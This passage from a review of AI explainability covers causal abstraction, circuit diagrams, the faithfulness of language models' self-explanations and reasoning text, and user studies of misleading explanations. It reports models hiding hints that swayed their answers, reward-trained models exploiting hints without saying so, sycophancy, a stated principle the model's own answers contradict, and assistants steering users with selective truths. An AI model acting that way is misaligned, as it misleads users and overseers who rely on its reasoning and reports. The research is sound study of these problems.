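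Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features that are most prominent on familiar data. In the bracket models, the squeezed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for harder cases. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might therefore help, though they expect some important features to be too weak for it to keep. They acknowledge that they studied small models and simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole chain of components could cause larger errors, but nobody can infer from these results how large the errors would be in a current language model.

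If a bank checks a summary of its model against last year's applicants and then opens branches in new towns, last year's score may be a poor guide to how well the summary describes the model's decisions about the new customers.

### When the translation does the work

Each cell in the bank's program has its own meaning, but in a neural network a single fact may be spread across many neurons (the network's individual units), and each neuron may carry parts of several facts. Researchers therefore translate the neurons' values into new coordinates and look for the summary's variables there. A common method learns a rotation, much like turning a map until the streets line up with the edges of the page. Geiger and colleagues report that this method works for a small network that compares pairs of shapes, even though the algorithm is not apparent from the network's raw weights.

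Rotation is simple, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated translations, which can produce misleading scores. Suppose a third program for the bank copies the applicant's four facts into four cells and then looks up the answer in a stored table of all 16 applicants. It never computes R. A researcher can still decide that the cells for income, customer status and address together represent R, and swap all three at once. The table then always returns the answer the summary predicts, so the score is 100% even though only the researcher's translation computes R.

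One could defend the summary even here, because those three facts affect the decision only through whether R holds. The summary correctly describes what would change Dana's result but not the steps the program follows, and readers can't tell from the score which of these two accounts it supports.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the translation can be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

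- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some internal state would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, though they accept that some can fail. The two-path program violates the second because its cells don't record the income of anyone with high debt. Where the assumptions hold, a perfect score can't show which of two rival algorithms the network uses.

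Their experiments went further than the theorem. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. They looked for an algorithm that picks the answer by checking the order of the names. Using a complicated translation, they found it with 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size, with random parameters. These models couldn't do the task, so the translation must have supplied the ability.

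They also note that the theorem proves only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. They compare the proof to an extreme case of overfitting, in which a procedure memorises its examples. When they tested a translation on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. But some of their translations worked on new test data, so testing on new inputs catches only part of the problem.

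Restricting the translation to rotations and similar linear maps also helps. Scores with these maps rose as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using them when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for doing so.

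*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that which translations are permitted should depend on what people want from a computational explanation. It also reports that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This is only weak support for linear maps, because most researchers have searched with linear maps and would have missed anything else.

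Despite these results, a high score is decent evidence if the translation is simple, the score holds on new inputs, and an untrained model scores much lower. But a lay user who reads "our summary matches the model's internal workings 98% of the time" can't tell whether these conditions are met.

### Circuit summaries of language models

A circuit summary is a diagram of the parts of a language model that contributed to a particular output, with arrows showing how they influenced each other. It is the closest thing researchers have to a high-level account of what the model did with a given prompt, and making one involves simplifying the model several times.

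*ADAG* (2026) describes an automatic system for making such diagrams. The system first builds a replacement for the language model that gives the same outputs but lets researchers trace influence as if it were linear. It then scores each neuron by its contribution to the output and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it groups the remaining neurons and describes each group in words. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, dropping neurons below the threshold is ignoring variables, and grouping the rest is merging them.

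Each step toward a higher-level description can lose something important. The replacement models that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) discusses hold attention fixed, so the diagram doesn't explain why the model drew on particular earlier words. For example, it can't show a reader why the model relied on one sentence of a document and not another.

The threshold can also remove more than it seems to. Suppose 20 neurons each contribute 2% of an output and another 100 each contribute 0.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the diagram shows only the first 20, which account for 40% of the output. It omits the other 60% because each of the remaining neurons falls below the threshold.

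Anthropic's traces captured only a fraction of the model's computation. They took hours to interpret even for short prompts, so nobody could produce one by hand for every letter a bank sends.

Part of that labour is sorting the components of the diagram into meaningful groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do this from a short description of each component. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The researchers also tried prompts about capitals that require an intermediate fact, such as asking for the capital of the state that contains a certain city. In 97 of 100 prompts, one of the groups corresponded to the intermediate fact.

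This result is encouraging for speed, but the 97% is the success rate for finding one expected step in a task where the researchers already knew what to look for. It doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain. Diagrams of ordinary text are harder to assess because nobody has a list of the right steps. As a simple proof of concept, Patel and colleagues automatically labelled 1,000 diagrams made from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review.

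The groups' names raise the same problem as "ability to repay". Suppose researchers write in a summary that the model "identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital". The group labelled "Texas" might respond to Texas in general, only to certain Texan cities, or to something correlated with both. Researchers can test the label with an interchange intervention. They copy in the same group's activity from a prompt about a city in California and check whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. If it does, the result supports the label for that pair of prompts. A reader who sees only the summary doesn't know whether anyone ran this test.

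## Letting a language model explain itself in words

Researchers need hours to interpret a diagram of a language model's inner workings, and most lay users couldn't read the result. Asking the model why it gave an answer is much easier. The model replies within seconds in ordinary language, and the user can ask follow-up questions. But the way the model produces this reply, called a self-explanation, doesn't guarantee that the reply describes what led to the answer.

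### How a self-explanation is produced

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, and then picking one. If a user asks "Why?" after an answer, the model does the same thing, producing words that are likely to follow a question, an answer and a request for reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that this makes genuine introspection unlikely, because the model has no extra information about how it reached its prediction.

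Suppose the invented bank replaces its four-input rule with a language model that reads applications and makes the same 16 decisions. The model rejects Dana, and a loan officer asks it why. Its training text contained many refusals that mention low income and very few that mention postcodes, so it is likely to produce "Her income is too low to support the loan" whether or not her address affected the decision.

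The explanation could still be right. When the model writes it, it is still processing the text of Dana's application and uses the same parameters that made the address count against her. Some information about the real reason may therefore end up in the explanation, and only experiments can show how much.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also change that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that asking for explanations affects how accurate a model's predictions are.

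### What training on approval rewards

Companies train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. People comparing two explanations can judge only how plausible each one is. If one explanation gives Dana's income as the reason and the other gives her postcode, they will probably prefer the first, and the training will reward it even if it is less faithful.

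Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users, adds to the problem because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, people may accept an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe.

This shows that approval training can reward explanations that are plausible but not faithful, but not that it makes explanations less faithful overall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of an open model, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of training. The results suggest that faithfulness may increase during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

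### Explanations, reasoning text and summaries

Sun distinguishes free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model processes it while producing the answer, whereas an explanation written afterward can't. In experiments on Claude models, researchers cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the answers depended on it much more in some tasks than in others.

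A language model may solve a problem differently from how its reasoning text describes, though readers can easily mistake the text for a transcript of the computation. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares the text to what a tutor might say while helping a student. By that comparison, the text is a reasonable description of how someone might solve the problem.

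*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for faithful reasoning text:

- It is sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer.
- It is complete if, once someone has read it, the original question reveals little more about what the answer will be.
- It is necessary if the answer actually depends on it.

Suppose the bank's language model writes, "Her debt is low but her income is not high, so reject." This text is incomplete because it leaves out her address, but it could still be necessary if deleting it would change the decision. Reasoning text can therefore influence an answer and still leave out something important.

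Users of chat products often see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text or an explanation written afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed AI companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gives developers summaries of its models' reasoning, not the text itself. Anthropic's options include a summary written by a model, and some of its newest models show no reasoning by default.

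Summaries of reasoning were less common for Anthropic's models in 2025. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, only about 5% of reasoning texts were long enough to be summarized (quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*).

A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out a great deal. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary of a mathematics solution kept only remarks about how to format the answer. But length is a poor measure of how much important reasoning a summary keeps, because the decisive reason may be a single sentence that a short summary includes or a long one omits.

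A summary can only convey what the reasoning text contains. If the reasoning text mentions the decisive factor 75% of the time, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the user sees that factor in only 60% of cases.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

To test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

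Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding misleading features to prompts in 2023, such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a larger test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning text mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When reward-based training taught models to exploit hints, their reasoning text mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning texts tended to be longer than faithful ones.

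These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young repeated it on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and found that reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly.

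Young also judged the same responses in two ways. The first was to search for telltale phrases and send only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The second was to ask a single language model whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 97.3% of responses counted as faithful under the first method but only 53.9% under the second. A response could pass the first test and fail the second if its reasoning mentions the professor but then presents the same answer as an independent conclusion.

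Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched 10,506 responses that had followed a hint for words related to it:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning text varied from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. These figures are rough because the keywords included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a long reasoning text could easily contain for other reasons. The prompt also told the models to choose exactly one answer, so some answers may have omitted the hint only because they were brief. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

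Planted hints are artificial, and a model could be more faithful on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to questions without hints. For example, it asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If a model says yes to both and gives plausible reasons each time, at least one of those explanations is probably a rationalization. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

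This is the same Claude model that mentioned only a quarter of the planted hints. The two results are compatible, because a search for contradictions finds only inconsistent answers. It would miss a model that always counts a listed address against an applicant but always gives her income as the reason.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues argue that tests based on hints and contradictions will stop working as models improve. A model that ignores misleading hints and doesn't contradict itself would pass these tests, but its explanations could still be unfaithful. They instead measure simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps somebody predict the model's answers to similar questions.

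The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes/no questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. They then choose a second patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two respects. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first model's answer and guesses what the first model will say about the second patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

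The test used 1,000 such pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in total, and averaged the results of five predictors. Earlier tests often made the second case by inserting random words or altering one detail, which could produce medical nonsense. Using real cases mostly avoids that problem.

The measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

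If the explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30. If accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, the gain is −0.20, which means the predictor made 20% more errors with the explanation than without it.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Before adjustment, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion held when the researchers changed the prompts and the set of predictors, and when they used reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

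Even a perfect explanation couldn't achieve a gain of 100%, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%.

### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is a sensible guess about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

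| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model having access to its own reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage too, and they don't write any. This is evidence against the strongest form of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument, because some information about the decision seems to reach the explanation.

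The table also shows that this contribution is small, because explanations by outside models achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. An outside model has no access to the original computation, so it can only guess which facts would matter to a model that gave this answer. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require self-knowledge, and a high gain on its own is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

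### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The highest rate was 15.1%, for a very small Qwen model.

One case involved a car that must either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue straight if the men and women swapped places. But when the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

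A preference for saving women would explain both of GPT-5.2's answers, while the principle it stated doesn't fit both. Two answers aren't enough to prove that the model has that preference, but they show that the principle didn't reliably describe what the model would do.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task. On the income data, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference, so most misleading explanations don't seem to result from hidden bias.

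The predictors in this study were language models, not lay people. They may notice details that a loan applicant would miss, or make mistakes that a person wouldn't. The study therefore shows that explanations contain useful information, but not that lay users can extract it. The measure also averages over yes/no questions, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters.

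### A letter can score well and leave out the address

The loan model shows another limit of simulatability gain. Ten possible applicants differ from Dana in one or two respects, and the bank would approve four of them. A reader who knows only that the bank refused Dana, and guesses that it would refuse all ten, is right about six. Suppose the reader then sees one of two letters and applies it literally to everyone.

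| What the letter tells Dana | Correct predictions out of 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "You would have got the loan with a high income." | 8 | 0.50 |
| "You would have got the loan with a high income or with an address outside the listed areas." | 7 | 0.25 |

Both letters are true, but Dana learns much more about her options from the second. It scores lower because the reader wrongly applies the part about addresses to people with high debt and to people who aren't existing customers. A reader who already knows that the bank never lends to people with high debt gets nine right with either letter. So the letter that leaves out the address may score higher than the one that mentions it, or the same.

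### People persuaded by explanations of wrong answers

People can also mistake a convincing explanation for evidence that an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

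| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation written after the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The table doesn't support this for reasoning text, because people who saw it accepted far more right answers but no more wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four percentage points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, and so could the seven-point improvement from arguments on both sides.

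In the study, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations, so they contained no inside information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers. People still rated 83% of them helpful for understanding that process, compared with 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning texts.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without clearly improving their decisions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. More persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, but the extra time spent reading didn't protect them against wrong predictions.

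In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers instructed language models to argue in one or two sentences that an answer was plausible, and separately that it was implausible, "no matter what". These arguments changed how plausible people found the answers. Because the models had been told which side to argue, the arguments didn't explain any choice the models had made, but a reader who saw only one of them couldn't have known that.

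A faithful explanation can help expose a wrong answer. If the bank's language model misreads Dana's income and reports the figure it used, she can spot the mistake and challenge it. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer look right, a danger that Herrewijnen and colleagues call adversarial helpfulness, using a term from earlier work.

### Training models to report what influenced them

If training on approval doesn't reward faithfulness, researchers can try to reward it directly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with two fairly small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They couldn't see which reasons a model used, so they added something to the question and checked whether the answer changed.

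In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose the reason. It chooses "to be helpful". The researchers then insert the word "secretly" before "stays late". If the answer changes to "to take credit", the insertion influenced the model, and a faithful explanation should mention the word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

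The model earns a reward of 1 when influence and mention agree, and 0 when they don't. It therefore can't succeed by mentioning every inserted word or by mentioning none. The researchers measure faithfulness across a dataset as the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers first trained the models to answer a yes/no question about whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this fairly well, and the correlation between their answers and whether the decision had actually changed rose from close to zero to over 0.66. But their explanations still didn't mention the insertions. Being able to identify an influence when asked evidently doesn't ensure that a model will mention it in its explanation.

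Rewarding disclosure worked better, raising the correlation between influence and mention to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions held out of training. If half of the insertions influence the answer and the explanations mention half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means that influence and mention agree about 83% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the other 17% of explanations would still mention an irrelevant insertion or omit one that mattered. The researchers found no sign that the models were cheating by copying long stretches of the question.

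The training did not transfer well to other kinds of influence. Training on random insertions made Llama3.1-8B somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but it didn't help Qwen3-8B do so. Training on users' opinions didn't help with random insertions. A bank could train its language model to disclose the effect of addresses by changing addresses and watching the decisions, but it couldn't assume that the model would then disclose an influence it hadn't tested.

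The reward also depends only on whether the explanation mentions a factor, not on whether it describes the factor's role correctly. For example, "Her address is in a listed area, but her income alone decided the matter" mentions Dana's address but is false.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models more modestly, to put another method's explanation into plain words. The bank could change Dana's income and address, one at a time, and record the decision each time. It could then ask a language model to write a letter based on those results. The language model wouldn't have to explain its own workings, but it could still leave something out or invent a cause, so the bank should check that the letter includes both results and adds no others.

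## What lay readers conclude from a simplified explanation

Even if the bank checks every sentence of a letter against its loan model, it may still not know what Dana will conclude, because she combines the letter with what she already believes about banks. To find out what people conclude from an explanation, researchers have to show it to them and then ask them about the model.

### Omission and distortion tested separately

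Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, varied omission and distortion separately. They call an explanation sound if what it contains is true of the system, and complete if it describes all of the system, so distortion reduces soundness and omission reduces completeness.

They built a music recommender that searched about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched a participant's, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. Each person had one of four sets of explanations on paper:

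- **Sound and complete:** examples of the real trees, all 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence in each choice, and a flow chart of the whole process.
- **Complete but distorted:** the same, except that a surrogate using a single feature, such as loudness, replaced the real trees.
- **Sound but incomplete:** the real trees, but only five similar listeners, no confidence figure and no flow chart.
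- **Medium on both:** a surrogate tree with several features, ten similar listeners and the confidence figure, but no flow chart.

The researchers scored each person from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people given the fullest explanations, which the researchers had expected to be overwhelming. The group with complete but distorted explanations had the second-highest average. People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores, as did most people with the medium version.

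Omission therefore seems to have harmed understanding more than distortion did, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only four or five people, and the scoring may favour complete explanations, because people who see more of a system have more correct things to say about it.

The real trees were also hard to follow. People who had them expressed an average of 7.0 doubts and questions, compared with 3.3 for the others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the trees distracted people from the flow chart, which people with sound explanations looked at 0.8 times each, compared with 1.4 times in the complete but distorted group. But only one of the two groups with sound explanations had the flow chart. If the 0.8 is an average over both groups, the people who had the chart looked at it about 1.6 times each, which would undermine the suggestion.

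Distortion did more damage to trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people given complete but distorted explanations, one of whom couldn't understand why the system kept going back to loudness. These people also wrongly rated their explanations as incomplete. Across all four groups, people's ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. If Dana senses that something is wrong with a letter, she probably can't tell whether the bank has left something out or stated something false.

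In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) also found that crude explanations can reduce trust. They told 57 psychology undergraduates at Cardiff University that an AI could identify a wine's region almost perfectly from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity. The students then tried to do the same. One group had no explanation, and the others had a surrogate decision tree one, two or three levels deep.

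Students with a tree identified the wines more accurately than students without one, but the depth of the tree made little difference to accuracy. Those with the deepest tree spent about three times as long on each wine as those with the shallowest. They also trusted the AI more and rated both the tree and their own understanding higher. Students with either of the two shallower trees trusted the AI less than students who had no explanation.

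Every student used the same AI, so its quality can't account for the difference in trust. Students apparently blamed the AI for the crudeness of the tree. With about 14 students in each group, the comparison with the group that got no explanation is only suggestive. The experiment also can't separate the effects of complexity and fidelity, because a deeper tree is more complicated and can match the AI more closely.

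### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

If distortion and omission were the only problems, people who could see all of a simple model should do best. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which adds up weighted features.

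The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups of about 250 saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. They saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models made the same rounded predictions, so the four groups differed only in how much of the model they saw. For each of 12 apartments, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

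The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Anyone who noticed the odd layout could have corrected for it.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its predictions on ordinary apartments any more closely than other people did, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

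The researchers suspected information overload: people were too busy with the weights to notice the layout. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The note almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights, which supports their explanation. They also went back to the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

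These explanations showed people the actual model, so they omitted and distorted nothing. A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore make people worse at noticing when the model is wrong, which is one of the main reasons they want an explanation. Zhang and colleagues summarise a DARPA programme that ran 11 user studies with about 12,700 participants. Most users liked the explanations and found them useful, but the explanations often overloaded them.

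### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

Readers can also understand everything in an explanation and then conclude things it doesn't say. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured this with 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about models that predicted a person's risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the researchers to ensure that every explanation was completely faithful.

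Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a map of how one person's result would change if two measurements changed, a counterfactual, and the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation.

After each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the importance chart shows how much the model uses BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values raise or lower the risk, so the correct answer to "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk" was "impossible to infer".

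| Explanation | Right about what it covered | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Someone guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so for three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at recognising what the explanation left open.

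The two explanations people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. Xuan and colleagues conclude that being easy to understand makes an explanation more misleading. That may be true, but a confused reader would also choose "impossible to infer", so confusion could account for part of the better result for counterfactuals. And a reader who knows that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes might sensibly call the statement about BMI true, even though the chart doesn't support it.

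Readers of the counterfactuals and the maps often assumed that the two measurements shown were the most important ones. Dana could make this mistake even with an accurate letter, by taking "You would have got the loan with a high income" to mean that income matters most to the bank. Debt matters more overall in the loan model, since high debt alone rules out half of all possible applicants.

According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues found that people used explanations of individual predictions to draw conclusions about the model in general.

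Giving people a complete list of the information a system uses doesn't prevent them from assuming that it uses more. All 17 people in the music study had such a list, and each at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics.

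### The feeling of having understood

In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who drew unsupported conclusions from the importance chart or from the model itself were more confident than people who saw that the explanation left the matter open. The difference wasn't statistically clear for the other two explanations. People who had a good understanding of what the explanations covered were no better than others at recognising what they left open.

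In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related effect, the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. An explanation of a model can create the same illusion, because a reader who follows each sentence may not notice which steps are missing until she has to supply them.

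Easy writing may strengthen readers' illusion of understanding. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues found that lay readers of easy popular-science texts agreed more with the claims, and relied more on their own judgement of them, than those who read harder texts. The readers were judging scientific claims rather than the workings of a model, so it is plausible but unproven that simple explanations of AI have the same effect.

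People can also be impressed by explanations they don't understand, so making explanations harder doesn't solve the problem. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, describe an experiment with three robots that took identical actions but explained them differently. One displayed only numerical estimates of how useful each possible action was, without explaining what the numbers meant or giving reasons for them. People with no background in AI took this robot to be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. People with a background in AI found it the hardest to understand but still judged it more intelligent, because they associated numbers with logical thinking. Some expected to use the numbers later to correct the robot's errors, although the numbers couldn't have revealed what caused an error.

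The researchers had included the numbers only as a baseline and didn't mean to mislead anyone. A bank that adds a score to Dana's letter to be open with her could accidentally have the same effect.

### True statements that change decisions

Someone who wants to mislead readers can deliberately exploit their habits. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 online participants to choose a route on a map that showed the travel time for each option. An AI assistant then recommended a route, usually a longer one, that suited the assistant's owner, such as a shopkeeper who wanted passing traffic, and the participants chose again.

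| Assistant's method | How often people changed route | Share who wanted it in their car |
|---|---|---|
| Long, true and mostly irrelevant detail | over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with worse routes only | over 43% | 38% |
| General formulas for time and distance | 15% | 6% |
| Flattery | 18% | 4% |

The remaining 12% wanted no assistant. The first assistant was entirely truthful, but its text gave no real reason for the recommendation. The second left out the routes that were at least as good as the one it recommended. These two assistants were the most persuasive and the most popular, so a company that let customers choose their favourite explanations could end up with the ones that mislead them most.

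Of the 50 participants, 88% changed their route at least once. This figure exaggerates the effect of the explanations, because some people will follow any recommendation. When Masters and colleagues had an assistant recommend a route against people's interests with no explanation, only a table of routes ranked by speed, people changed their minds 10.7% of the time. Formulas and flattery raised that rate by only a few percentage points, while irrelevant detail and one-sided comparison roughly quadrupled it. Participants knew nothing about the roads except the travel times, so some may reasonably have supposed that the assistant knew more. The experiment with exam answers suggested a similar problem with one-sided explanations by language models.

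### The same explanation for different jobs

Whether a simplification misleads also depends on what the reader needs to do. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that give each feature a weight for a single decision. They used computer-simulated readers to predict which qualities of an explanation would help with which task, then checked the predictions with people.

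Faithfulness mattered for checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, such as gender, and for predicting its decision. Robustness, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, mattered for predicting what the model would do if the input changed. How useful a short explanation was depended on how much mental effort the reader could give it.

These results fit the needs of two people who might read about Dana's loan. Dana wants to know what to change, so a few reliable facts may serve her better than a full account. An official checking whether the bank discriminates between neighbourhoods needs to know about every use of addresses, however small. A single summary for both readers could be good for Dana but useless to the official.

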